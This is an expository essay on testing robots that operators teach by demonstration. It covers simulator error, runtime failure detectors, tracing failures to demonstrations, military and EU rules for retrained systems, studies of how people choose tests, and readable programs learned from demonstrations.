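In *PrimeSim* (2026), the simulated success rates of eight policies differed from the correct rates by 2.8 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that its training method cut the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points. Both papers took the correct rates from an ordinary hand-built simulator, so these figures don't include any additional error from differences between that simulator and a real robot.

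Simulator errors often overstate the robot's success. The simulators that *DreamTrue* improved on tended to show failed grasps as successful ones. *PlayWorld* (2026), whose predictions had a correlation of 0.877 with real success rates, also describes false successes that led to large errors. Both simulators compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were on the real robot. One likely reason is that robot recordings consist mostly of successes, as Tu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). They also trained their simulator on deliberately spoiled actions, such as closing the gripper at the wrong moment. They had no video of what would have happened next, so they rewarded the simulator for following the action and looking physically plausible, which means the failures it shows may differ from those that would have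 occurred.

An average error of 2.8 points is too large for a tester who needs to show a failure rate below 1 percent. Ten thousand simulated runs would give a precise failure rate for the simulator, but they would not reduce the difference between the simulator and the stream.

Unfamiliar places are harder still to check. Jeon and colleagues edited their starting pictures to look like a mine tunnel, a disaster site and six other extreme settings. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the real ones, but the real ones came from the original settings. The policies might rank the same way in a real mine, or the simulator might be changing only how the scene looks while still predicting what would happen in a laboratory.

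Learned simulators look more useful for deciding where to test. A tester could simulate hundreds of layouts overnight and use the next day's real runs to test those where the policy did worst. If the simulator was wrong about one of them, the tester would waste only a few real runs.

### Alarms during a run

Since tests will always miss some conditions, a detector that stopped the robot in time would make the misses less costly. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes one called Sentinel, which has two parts. The first relies on the fact that many policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive plans therefore overlap, and Sentinel adds up how much they disagree about the same future moments:

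score = sum over all replans of distance(old plan, new plan).

It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold that 95 percent of a set of successful runs stayed below. The second part is a model that uses the video to assess whether the robot is making progress.

Checking a robot's plans works well when the robot keeps changing them. In simulated tests where the robot mostly stuck to a wrong plan, this check caught only 44 percent of failures, while the check and the video model together caught 93 percent. A robot with the gravel rule would probably drive straight into the pool, so stopping it would depend on whether the video model recognized deep water in time. In Agia's tests, that model took 14 seconds on average to answer.

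In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a detector that raises an alarm only when two other signs occur together: the robot's observations are unlike those from its earlier successful runs, and its candidate actions are widely scattered. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) broke the policy's internal activity into features, matched many of them to concepts such as "gripper near the bowl," and trained an alarm on how those features behaved in successful and failed runs.

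| Detector | Test | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agia | Real robot pushing a chair | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Römer and colleagues, sensitive setting | Three simulated and two real tasks | 91% | 35% |
| Römer and colleagues, stricter setting | The same | 72% | 16% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Four simulated tasks with π0.5 | 99% | 3% |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Real robot putting a pot and lid on a stove | 8 of 11 | 1 run |

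At these rates, false alarms would outnumber real ones, because most runs of a usable robot succeed. If a robot failed in 50 of 1,000 runs, the sensitive setting would catch about 46 of those failures but also stop about 333 of the 950 good runs, so only one alarm in eight would be real. The stricter setting would stop 152 good runs and miss 14 failures. Römer and colleagues included many unfamiliar scenes in their tests, so the detector might raise fewer false alarms in routine work. Still, a soldier who gets seven false alarms for every real one will soon start ignoring the alarms.

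Their method has a mathematical guarantee, but only about false alarms. For new successful runs like those used to set the thresholds, the chance of an alarm stays below a level the user chooses. A guarantee about missed failures would require examples of failures, which the method is designed to work without. The setting that caught 91 percent lacks even the false-alarm guarantee.

Detectors can also miss or misidentify failures. When a real robot stacked two cups inside a third, Ahmed and colleagues' alarm caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first. Their method can also describe what went wrong, but it identified the right failure in only 3 of the 8 stove runs where they could check. It selects descriptions from a list of concepts that the researchers fixed in advance, so it could report gravel only if gravel was on the list.

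Each new task an operator teaches may also be new to the detector. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared six failure predictors on tasks kept out of their training. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.648, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures a predictor catches and the share of successes it does not flag.

### Tracing a failure to its demonstrations

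Once a test has exposed a failure, somebody has to work out what to change. Agia describes a method called CUPID that estimates which demonstrations helped and which did harm. The direct approach would be to retrain the policy without each demonstration in turn, but that takes far too long. CUPID uses an approximation called an influence function to estimate how strongly each recorded action pushed the policy toward each action it took in the test runs. Leaving out a scaling factor, a demonstration's total is

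influence = average over test runs of (R × its influence on the actions in that run),

where R is 1 if the run succeeded and −1 if it failed. Demonstrations that mostly supported the actions in failed runs come out lowest, and they are the first to go.

One of Agia's experiments involved a hidden shortcut much like the soldier's. A robot had to pull a book from a shelf, using one motion if another book lay on top and a different motion if not. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with one background color. In tests against a white background, the robot often chose its motion by the color and succeeded in 11 of 25 runs. After CUPID rebalanced the demonstrations, a retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25. A rival method, which learned to tell failed scenes from successful ones, apparently identified the book on top as the cause of failure instead of the background.

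CUPID needed only 25 test runs for each of the real tasks, but the fault had to show up in those runs. The soldier would first have to find a stream with gravel beside deep water. Even then, all five demonstrations support the gravel rule equally well, so removing some would leave the robot with fewer examples of the same rule. The book experiment worked because the recordings already included examples of each motion against each color. The soldier would have to give new demonstrations, though a list of the five that led the robot into the pool might prompt somebody to notice what they have in common.

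### What the rules require after retraining

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, issued a warning about systems that keep learning. It said "challenges remain for continual certification" that they do not learn behavior outside their intended use. The U.S. Army quoted the warning when it announced its river-crossing plan.

The best-known US rule is the Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and requires further testing when a system changes after its first operational tests. The soldier's load carrier is not a weapon, so the directive would not apply to it unless somebody armed it. A Defense Department manual from December 2024 covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems more broadly. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is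 Up For Debate*, the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI, so it would not determine whether a retrained robot needs ten clean runs or 299.

The directive may also change soon, or may have changed already. As of March 2026, it had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days (by September 3) and yearly reviews after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

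Congress may write some of this into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's text that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, specify criteria for testing and set up a record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's independent test office would have to make sure that systems work in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

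The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027, explicitly covers machines that learn, using the term "self-evolving behaviour." It exempts machinery built specially for military or police use, so it applies to robots made for growers and factory workers but not to those made for soldiers. A manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the manufacturer intends the machine's behavior to evolve after sale, and the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. An outside body must assess any machine-learning system with self-evolving behavior that performs a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes near.

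Under the regulation, whether a lesson requires a new assessment depends on whether the manufacturer planned for the change. Someone who makes a change the manufacturer did not plan for can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. A factory worker who teaches an arm to stack a new kind of box is probably within the plan, but one who teaches it to reach over the barrier may not be.

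### What operators would say

Operators could fairly answer that a distant tester can miss things too. The tester can draw ten streams from a list of 40, but somebody has to write the list, and only people who work in the area know which streams flood in spring or which bank collapsed last week. Testers who had never seen the valley might run a robot on concrete ramps for 50 hours and approve it even though it cannot cross mud.

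They would also object to the delay. Wigness and colleagues corrected an Army robot in the field, and it retrained in at most 30 seconds. Repeating 299 ten-minute crossings after each correction would take about 6,000 times as long, and people would have to carry the robot's load through the water until it was approved. Few soldiers would bother to correct the robot under such a rule, and many would keep using a policy with a known fault because it was already approved.

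Some lessons cannot wait for independent testing. Craig Lennon, the Army researcher behind the river-crossing scenario, suggested that soldiers might need to teach a damaged robot new ways to move when the old ones no longer work. No test center could try every kind of damage in advance.

This suggests that a single test series cannot serve for both the first approval and every later lesson, though ten clean crossings near camp are still no better evidence than before.

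### Teaching within fixed limits

One workable arrangement is to give the robot a safety function that teaching cannot change. Suppose the supplier fits the load carrier with a depth sensor and a simple program that stops it in water deeper than 40 centimeters, whatever the policy commands. An independent tester drives the robot toward deep water 299 times and confirms that it always stops. Teaching does not change this program, so the test result remains valid after every lesson, as long as the sensor, load and speed stay within the tested conditions.

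A robot with the gravel rule would then still cross only 30 of the 40 streams, but it would halt at the ten bad ones instead of driving in, so the soldier would lose a few minutes each time instead of a robot. The soldier could reasonably accept a much higher rate of halts than of lost robots. If halting at one stream in four is tolerable, about ten successful crossings at randomly drawn streams are enough after each lesson, and testing takes under two hours instead of 50.

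The EU rules also encourage manufacturers to keep the emergency stop separate from the taught policy, because a conventional stop avoids the third-party assessment that a self-evolving one would need. But a fixed limit protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw, so a depth stop doesn't protect against a fast current or soft mud.

Limits can also apply to the teaching itself. In the Army's maze experiment, a demonstration changed only eight settings of an existing navigation system. A tester could approve a range for each setting in advance and let operators teach within those ranges. But the settings interact, so the tester would need to try them in combination. Testing every combination of just the highest and lowest values would mean testing 2^8 = 256 versions of the robot.

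The operator and the tester can also share the choice of conditions if the operator lists the places where the robot will work and a random draw picks which ones to test. Another member of the unit could run the tests on the spot, so the robot would not have to go back to a test center. The robot would need a longer series only for a new kind of task, a heavier load or a new valley. A learned simulator could rerun the old tests overnight, for conditions it reproduces well, as a first check that the latest lesson had not made the robot worse at an earlier one. The draw would still never pick a stream that the operator had left off the list.

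## Do operators choose tests that reveal the fault?

The choice of tests determines which faults can be found. People who trust operators expect them to choose well because they know the job and its difficult cases. Skeptics expect operators' tests to miss the same situations as their demonstrations. Sena and Howard ran two relevant experiments, both with teachers who had no background in robotics or machine learning.

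### A maze with every failure in view

In the first experiment, 30 people taught a small robot arm to move through a flat maze. They gripped the end of the arm and guided it from a 20-by-6-centimeter start zone past two obstacles to a goal. The robot had to learn to reach the goal from anywhere in the start zone. Sena and Howard scored it by calculating the path it would take from each of 140 starting points across the zone.

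Everyone taught the robot three times, once without seeing the robot's paths. Another time, they saw a picture of all 140 paths after each demonstration, with successful paths in green and failures in red. The other time, they had the picture and were also given a set of rules, which were to surround their first demonstration with green and then work toward the area with the most red.

Median teaching efficiency (the share of the task learned, divided by the number of demonstrations) was 7.6 percent for people without the picture or the rules, 13.4 percent with the picture, and 14.0 percent with both. At those rates, seven demonstrations would cover about 53 percent of the start zone without the picture and 94 percent with it. The paper describes the gain from the picture as an improvement of approximately 180 percent, but 13.4 is about 1.8 times 7.6, an increase of 76 percent. Adding the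 rules made no significant difference, presumably because people could see from the picture where to go next.

People working blind tended to stop too early. Seven did reasonably well anyway, but most did badly. With the picture, everyone came close to covering the whole zone. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, since Sena and Howard do not report varying the order of the three conditions.

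The picture showed what the robot would do from every starting point, so nobody had to choose a test. People can evidently teach well when a computer displays all the failures, but the maze experiment could not show whether they can find the failures themselves.

### A plant tray with too many positions to watch

The second experiment came much closer to an operator's situation. Sena and Howard recruited 36 workers at a horticultural production site, people who knew plant sorting well, and had them teach a robot arm to pick a plant from a tray of 100 and drop it in a bin. Each worker taught the robot from scratch in three sessions of up to 15 minutes. There were four groups of nine, which differed in what they saw the robot do during a session:

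- **No feedback.** The workers saw no runs until the session was over. They could then ask for runs at plants of their choice.
- **Replay.** After each demonstration, the robot attempted the same plant again.
- **System-chosen tests.** After each demonstration, the robot attempted five plants, one in each corner of the tray and one in the center.
- **Self-chosen tests.** The workers could ask for a run at any plant whenever they liked.

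| Group | Mean efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Undemonstrated states | Share of all positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 12.78% | 54 | 499 | 18% |
| Replay | 13.89% | 51 | 619 | 23% |
| System-chosen tests | 23.54% | 6 | 827 | 31% |
| Self-chosen tests | 15.34% | 39 | 485 | 18% |

The last column assumes that the counts cover all three sessions, which makes 9 × 3 × 100 = 2,700 positions per group.

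System-chosen tests raised efficiency by 8 to 11 percentage points over the other groups, and all three differences were significant. Self-chosen tests were only 2.6 points ahead of no feedback. The paper describes the gain from system-chosen tests as an improvement of about 169 percent, but this is again a ratio, since that group's efficiency of 23.54 is about 1.7 times the average of the other three.

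The gap grew with practice. In the first session, the group with system-chosen tests was not significantly ahead of the replay or self-chosen groups. By the third session, its efficiency had reached 27.0 percent, compared with 13.7 percent for workers who chose their own tests.

The paper doesn't report which plants people tested or how often, so it is unclear why choosing their own tests helped them so little. They may have tried plants next to the ones they had just demonstrated, tested too rarely, or tested sensibly and misread what they saw. Each of these problems would need a different remedy. The no-feedback group was also a stronger baseline than its name suggests, because its members could watch runs of their own choosing between sessions. Sena and Howard conclude that novices can't be expected to know how to test for generalization without training, which is one reasonable reading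 of the result.

Replay had a small advantage, since nobody in that group demonstrated on the wrong plant, while workers in each of the other groups did so three or four times. Seeing the robot repeat a mistake probably helps people notice it. But for the soldier, replay means sending the robot back across the stream it just crossed, where both rules work.

### More efficient teaching, less complete robots

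The workers with system-chosen tests wasted almost no demonstrations, but their robots still failed at 827 positions. Robots taught by workers who chose their own tests failed at 485.

This is possible because efficiency rises whenever the number of demonstrations falls faster than the coverage. A robot that can pick 69 of the 100 plants after three demonstrations scores 69 / 3 = 23 percent, while one that can pick 82 after five scores 82 / 5 = 16 percent. These figures are close to the real averages, so teachers probably gave about three demonstrations per session if the system chose their tests and about five if they chose their own.

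Sena and Howard offer two explanations. The teachers may have stopped early because they thought the robot had seen enough, or they may have run out of time, since the five 25-second test runs after every demonstration took more than two minutes. If they gave only about three demonstrations, the tests took around six of the 15 minutes. That left nearly nine minutes for setting up and giving three demonstrations, so lack of time may not be the full explanation.

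Some operators may have stopped because all five tests went well. If a robot's 31 failures were scattered at random over the tray, all five tests would succeed about 16 percent of the time. But the five positions never changed, and an operator who sees the robot fail in the top left corner will naturally demonstrate that corner. After a few rounds, the robot may pass all five tests and still miss plants in between. Drawing five new positions for each round of tests would make this less likely.

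For a grower deciding whether to put the robot to work, coverage matters far more than efficiency. Two more demonstrations take a few minutes once, while 13 more positions where the robot can't pick a plant cause trouble on tray after tray. The system-chosen tests led to the worst coverage, and the self-chosen ones did about as well as no feedback (485 failing positions against 499). Neither kind of test noticeably improved coverage, at least within 15 minutes.

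The results are also only indirect evidence about the workers' judgment, because nobody asked them where they thought the robot would fail. In Sena and Howard's framework, an undemonstrated state is a sign that the teacher overestimated the robot, but a worker who ran out of time may have known that the robot would fail on the bottom row.

Only the plant's position on the tray varied, so testing the corners and the center was an obvious way for the researchers to spread out their tests. Streams vary in more ways, and five spread evenly over a map could all have gravel at the shallow place. Sena and Howard leave it to future work to find good test sets automatically for tasks in general.

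### Does training help?

If novices can't be expected to test well without training, it makes sense to train them. Researchers have shown that training can make people much better at teaching robots, but they trained people to give demonstrations, not to test what the robot had learned.

The strongest results come from *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026), which began with a simulation where every demonstration succeeded. When the demonstrations followed similar paths with a similar grip and timing, the resulting policies succeeded in 87.5 percent of grasping runs and 62.5 percent of peg-insertion runs. Varying the path, grip or timing alone cut success by 70 percentage points on average. The robot had only 30 demonstrations to learn from, and inconsistent ones seem to have left it without a clear pattern to follow.

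They then recruited 20 novices. Half practiced with a headset that displayed a corridor to move through, the right way to grip and a speed bar. The other half practiced just as much without these cues. After practice, everyone gave demonstrations without the cues, and the researchers trained a new policy on each person's demonstrations.

| Task | Robots taught by trained people | Robots taught by the others |
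|---|---|---|
| Lifting a prism, before and after practice | 14% → 75% | 17% → 15% |
| Lifting a cube, before and after practice | 22% → 91% | 22% → 25% |
| Putting two objects in a bowl in order | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Picking up five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

These are large effects, and the trained group had practiced only on the prism. The right-hand column shows that 90 practice demonstrations without guidance made people no better at lifting either block, so experience with a robot doesn't necessarily make someone a good teacher of it.

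The participants' job was to move consistently, not to look for a fault, and the researchers ran the test runs. A soldier who had taken the course might give five consistent crossings, all at shallow places with gravel banks. People can move consistently in different places. In the obstacle task, they demonstrated routes on both sides, and the robots used both. But the course did not teach them how to choose the places.

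In an earlier study by the same group, the computer made that choice for people. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) reports two experiments with 32 novices each, one on a simulated arm and one on a small real one. The computer put the arm in a particular state, and the person showed which way it should go and how strongly. Half the participants then saw an arrow for the correct action next to an arrow for their own. After eight rounds of this, they taught without the arrows. On the simulated arm, their teaching error (the distance between the settings the robot learned and the correct ones) was about half what it had been at the start, both for the skill they had practiced and for one they hadn't. On the real arm, the error for the unpracticed skill fell by 77 percent. Zhu and colleagues had the computer choose the states partly because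 the plant-tray work had suggested that people often struggle to pick states that test how well a robot generalizes. This made the experiment cleaner, but it did not address that difficulty.

Practice across different jobs also helps. In *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability to Perform Hierarchical Abstraction* (Moorman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023), 28 people spent three hours teaching an arm to pack boxes, set a table, mix soil and dispense medicine. They tried to break each job into steps the robot could reuse, then watched a video of how an expert approached it. With each new job, they chose more reusable steps, repeated themselves less and finished sooner. However, they never saw the robot perform what they taught it, so they had no chance to learn how to check it. Moorman and colleagues note that this may also have reduced participants' motivation to improve.

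A robot's success at the positions where it was taught can be a good guide to its success nearby. In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization* (Sakr, Li and colleagues, 2022), 27 people, some with robotics experience, taught a robot to press buttons on two faces of a box. Policies that did well at the nine positions people had demonstrated on a face also tended to do well on a grid of 49 positions covering it, with a correlation of 0.85.

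*Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (2025) comes closer to training people to choose. People teach under the robot's guidance, then select demonstrations themselves for a similar task. But the study measures what carries over by the final policy's success rate, so a person could score well without being able to name any case where the robot fails.

Operators demonstrate well by showing the right action clearly and in much the same way each time. To test well, they have to imagine how the robot could have got the right answer for the wrong reason, and then find a place where that reason gives the wrong answer. Practice at steering smoothly would not teach the soldier to lead the robot to a mud bank.

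### People who test classifiers

Better evidence on how people choose tests comes from outside robotics, in research on classifiers. A classifier is a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, such as junk mail and real mail. Testing one takes seconds, and often only the user knows the right answer.

Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014), in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle*, had 48 people look for mistakes in a classifier that sorted online messages into cars, motorcycles, computers and religion. None had studied computer science beyond an introductory course. Each set of 200 messages contained about 30 mistakes, and participants had ten minutes per set. Left to choose for themselves, they found 6.5 mistakes on average. Three other versions of the program suggested which messages to check:

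| How the program chose messages to suggest | Mistakes found |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 6.5 |
| Messages with few of the most telling words | 10.0 |
| Messages least like the training examples | 10.3 |
| Messages the classifier was least sure about | 12.2 |

The versions with suggestions also applied each verdict automatically to similar messages, so the suggestions were not the only difference. Participants could judge individual answers. When they marked one as definitely right, it agreed with the message's original category 94 percent of the time. They had trouble finding the mistakes among all the correct answers. People who checked more messages found more mistakes when they had suggestions, but there was no sign that checking more helped without them.

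In separate computer experiments, Groce and colleagues simulated two ways a beginner might naturally choose tests: picking the most typical example of each category, and picking messages with many words that strongly indicate a category. Neither usually did better than picking at random, and sometimes they did significantly worse, because even a poor classifier gets the typical cases right. The researchers were guessing that people would choose this way and had not observed it. An operator who tests a robot at a shallow stream crossing with a gravel bank would also be choosing a typical case.

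Suggesting the messages with the lowest classifier confidence worked best overall, but it had a serious weakness: it could leave out mistakes made with high confidence. One message, which asked whether anyone knew about a group called Mission Aviation Fellowship, belonged under religion, but the classifier filed it under computers with high confidence. Only 9 of the 24 people who had this message in their set caught the mistake when the program suggested low-confidence messages, compared with 19 of 23 when it suggested messages with few telling words. Choosing tests by a robot's low confidence would likewise leave out the deep pool if the robot applied the gravel rule there with high confidence.

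In most of the computer experiments, choosing the tests least like the training examples worked better against such confident mistakes. This method could suit the soldier, who could pick the streams that look least like the first five without suspecting gravel. But the measure of likeness has to include the stream's banks as well as its width.

The participants in that study hadn't trained the classifier. In *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning*, Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman (2011) studied people who had. One of their cases is the best evidence that teachers can sometimes find their own robots' faults.

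A professional cellist built classifiers to recognize how she was bowing, including the bow's direction and speed, from sensors in the bow. She recorded examples, trained a classifier in seconds, then played and watched its output. She rated each version from 1 to 10. Fiebrink and colleagues later compared her ratings with scores from cross-validation, a standard check that repeatedly trains a classifier on some of the examples and counts how many of the rest it gets right.

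On four of six tasks, the musician tended to give lower ratings to the versions of the classifier that did better in cross-validation, though some of these comparisons rest on very few versions. The disagreement came from flaws in her training examples. In one task, a whole category of examples had the wrong label. In the other three, she had probably varied something else along with the bowing without realizing it, such as which string she was playing, and the classifier had learned to tell the strings apart. The examples held back for cross-validation had the same flaws, so the classifier scored well on them. She found the problems by playing, fixed her examples and ended up with a classifier she rated 10 on each of the four tasks.

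A person had taught this model herself, and it misgeneralized. Her own tests with the strings exposed the fault, which the standard check could not detect.

Several things made this easier for her than it would be for the soldier. A bow stroke takes a moment and the result appears at once, whereas a worker at the plant tray could fit at most 36 runs into 15 minutes. Players ordinarily move between strings, which soon separates the effect of the bowing from that of the string, while ordinary work near camp never separates shallow water from gravel. A wrong label does no harm in her case. She also had the researchers working beside her, and she had to try every version in order to rate it.

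It is also unclear whether she found every fault, because only she rated the finished classifiers. But she did get better at avoiding the problem. By the end, for tasks she expected to be easy, she deliberately varied the string, the bow position, the speed and her starting height above the string.

In another of the studies, 21 students built their own gesture-controlled instruments. They too tested by hand more often than by cross-validation (4.8 times per task against 1.0), but the five who commented on cross-validation were less demanding and treated a high score as reliable evidence. One ran it to see if Wekinator, the software, "thought that my model was a good one." Some musicians also worked around faults by avoiding the gestures that triggered them, but a soldier can't always avoid a river where the robot fails.

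### The missing experiment

Researchers hadn't planted the faults the cellist found, so nobody knows how many others she missed. To measure how often teachers find a fault, researchers would have to plant a known misgeneralization in each teacher's robot and count how many teachers noticed it. No published experiment seems to have done this.

Several studies partly address this question, but their participants already knew that something was wrong, so they didn't have to discover that a fault existed. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, which used *Space Invaders*, participants hadn't taught either of the two programs and knew that one was faulty. *ASQ-IT* (2023), the earlier version of the faulty-car study, had 13 participants, all of whom had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Some could query the system about what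 the car did, which is a form of choosing tests. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) had 13 people repair a program that they knew couldn't finish a level of *Super Mario Bros.* One of its bugs made Mario run into enemies when there were coins above him.

Other studies involve suitable participants but have different purposes. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) examines what care providers still struggle with after training and feedback, as they teach a robot household tasks they define themselves over several visits. *Understanding and Quantifying Human Factors in Programming from Demonstration* (Mehak, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes a study on a pilot factory line in which some participants would learn how the robot learns. The study would measure teaching quality and workload. Researchers could plant a fault in either setting.

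A version for growers might have 60 growers each teach a robot to remove yellowing plants. For half of them, every yellowing plant on the practice trays is in a black pot and every healthy one is in a green pot. For the rest, the pots are mixed. The researchers use other trays to check that the first group's robots have learned to pick black pots and that the second group's have not. Each grower then gets 15 minutes to test the robot, with a supply of plants and pots of both colors and no hint that anything is wrong. Afterward, the growers say whether they would put the robot to work, which of 20 new trays it would fail on, and what it goes by when it picks a plant.

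Growers' verdicts on sound robots matter as much as their verdicts on faulty ones, since a grower who rejects every robot will catch every fault. Suppose the growers approve 27 of the 30 sound robots and 18 of the 30 faulty ones. A grower's approval then multiplies the odds that a robot is sound by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. If half of all robots were sound beforehand, approval would raise the probability only from 50 to 60 percent. Even 30 faulty robots would give only a rough estimate of how often growers reject them. If growers rejected 12 of the 30, the true rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 59 percent.

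Growers who hadn't taught these robots could then test them, as could a computer that picks combinations of plant and pot at random. If the other growers found the black-pot rule much more often than the teachers did, that would be good evidence that teachers overlook the same things when testing as they did when teaching. If the teachers found it as often as the random tests did, it would be hard to justify taking the choice of tests away from them for faults of this kind.

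The length of a test would also be worth varying. The cellist could try another stroke whenever she had a doubt, but few people would test so often if each try took ten minutes. If growers found the fault when a run took five seconds but not when it took five minutes, the remedy would be to make tests quicker, and operators could still choose them.

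## Can people find the fault in a written rule or program?

A grower would hardly need test trays if the robot came with a readable copy of its rule, because anyone who knows the job can see what is wrong with "remove plants in black pots." This is the hope behind end-user programming, in which people who are not programmers make programs for their own work. If a system turns demonstrations into a program or a specification, the teacher can read what it learned before it acts. The soldier would see the word "gravel" in the rule and would not have to find a stream where gravel and shallow water don't occur together.

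The teacher still has to read the rule, understand it and think of a case where it goes wrong. People have had trouble with each of these steps.

### Two programs from one recording

Suppose a unit's clerk has to put Smith's phone number in a weekly report. The clerk records the job once by opening the roster, selecting the third row, copying the phone number and pasting it into the report. Smith is in the third row that day, so two programs fit the recording equally well:

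| Program | On the day of the recording | After a new name pushes Smith down to row 4 | After Jones replaces Smith in row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the number from row 3 | Smith's number | Somebody else's number | Jones's number |
| Copy the number from the row named "Smith" | Smith's number | Smith's number | Nothing to copy |

The right program depends on what the clerk meant. If the report needs Smith, the program should look for the name. If it needs the duty officer, whom the roster always lists third, the program should use row 3. Recording the job again next week would not show which program is right if Smith were still in the third row.

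Reading the program could reveal the fault without a test, because a clerk who sees "row 3" may remember that people join and leave the unit. But "row 3" also describes exactly what the clerk did, so a clerk who has never thought about the order of the names could agree with it. The soldier has a better chance of noticing the fault, because "cross where there is gravel" looks odd.

If there are four ways to describe the row, two to describe the column and two to describe the place in the report, then 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 programs fit one recording of a three-part job, and a person or the software has to choose among them.

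### Scripts that people could read

Lau (2008), in *Why PBD Systems Fail*, asked why programming by demonstration (PBD) had not caught on despite a great deal of published research. In PBD, a computer records a person doing a task on the screen and writes a program to repeat it. Lau had helped build three such systems, which differed in how much of the program people could see.

Sheepdog learned from experts how to repair the network settings of Windows laptops. It stored what it learned as a statistical model, and the only way to see what a procedure would do was to run it. The system administrators it was meant for worried that a procedure might wipe a client's hard disk.

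SMARTedit, a text editor, displayed its commands, such as "set the CharWeight to 1," which made text bold. Users wanted descriptions more like "delete all hyperlinks," and they wanted to fix a wrong command by editing it instead of giving more examples.

CoScripter came closest to the ideal. It recorded tasks on websites as a list of steps in something close to everyday English, so that people could read the script and trust it to do nothing unexpected. However, the software still had to interpret each step on the current page, and it sometimes chose the wrong action. One wrong action in the middle usually made all the later steps go wrong, yet CoScripter reported that it had finished successfully. Lau observed that few users watched closely enough to notice.

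Reading such a script can reveal a fault in the script but not a fault in how the software carries it out. "Click the Search button" is a good instruction, but on a page with two Search buttons it doesn't determine what the software will do. Lau draws on user studies and informal comments and gives no counts, so it is unclear how often either kind of fault occurred.

### Reading the program or answering questions

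Microsoft received the same complaints about FlashExtract, which learns from examples how to pull data out of text files. Expert users objected that they could not see how it worked, so Microsoft added an option to display the program it had chosen. One of the experts found the program hard to understand, responding, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am."

This story comes from *User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015). The researchers' software, FlashProg, learns from text that the user highlights in a document. As many as 10^30 programs can fit a few highlights, too many to list, so the researchers then built two ways to choose among them.

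One was a program viewer, which translated the best candidate program into English and offered up to five alternatives for each part. The English was not always helpful. For example, the correct program for extracting the authors from a list of publications was "extract everything between first whitespace and first occurrence of Dot after CamelCase." Mayer and colleagues admit that even a programmer would not easily come up with that.

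The other way was to ask the user questions:

1. The software takes its best program and swaps parts of it to make up to ten others that also fit the examples.
2. It runs them on the user's own document and finds the first place where the results differ.
3. It asks which piece of text it should highlight there, such as "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards," or neither.
4. It adds the answer to the examples and learns again, which rules out some of the programs.

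In most of the researchers' trials, five rounds of questions or fewer were enough for each kind of data.

The clerk could answer questions like these without ever having thought about the order of the names. If the clerk's folder contained a roster with Smith in row 4, the software could ask whether to copy Smith's number or the one in row 3. But the software compares the two programs only on documents that the user already has. If Smith is in row 3 in all of them, the programs give the same results and the software has nothing to ask. A robot that asked the soldier about pictures of nearby streams would have the same limitation.

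Mayer and colleagues tested both methods on 29 people, all but one of whom had done some programming. Each person extracted data from three files, once with each of three versions of the software: a basic version, one with the program viewer and one with questions. The researchers counted errors at 31 places in the files where the extraction could easily go wrong.

People made fewer errors with either the questions or the program viewer than with the basic version, and took no longer. The evidence is stronger for the questions (p = 0.01) than for the viewer (p = 0.06), although the paper describes both effects as significant. The two methods differed much more in use. When they had the chance, 27 people answered questions, but only 13 used the viewer, even though it opened by itself. Nine of those 13 did not report trying the alternatives.

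Fewer than half of the participants used the text, even though it was in English and most of them were programmers. This is rather discouraging for the idea that people will read what a computer has learned. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people may have made fewer errors with the viewer simply because they spent more time looking at the screen. More than 50 other people gave up before finishing the last file, so the 29 who finished were probably more patient than most.

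The questions also made people somewhat more confident in their results, but not significantly more willing to trust the program on other files. That seems right, since the questions covered only the file in front of them.

### Software agents that learn from a recording

The idea has returned in software agents. Since December 2025, users of Anthropic's browser agent have been able to teach it a workflow by recording the steps, according to the company's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). OpenAI had a version for the Mac by June 2026, when Vaughan's *Record and Replay* (2026) described how it works. In July, Anthropic released a version that watches the screen and listens to the user, Android Authority's *Forget prompts* (2026) reported.

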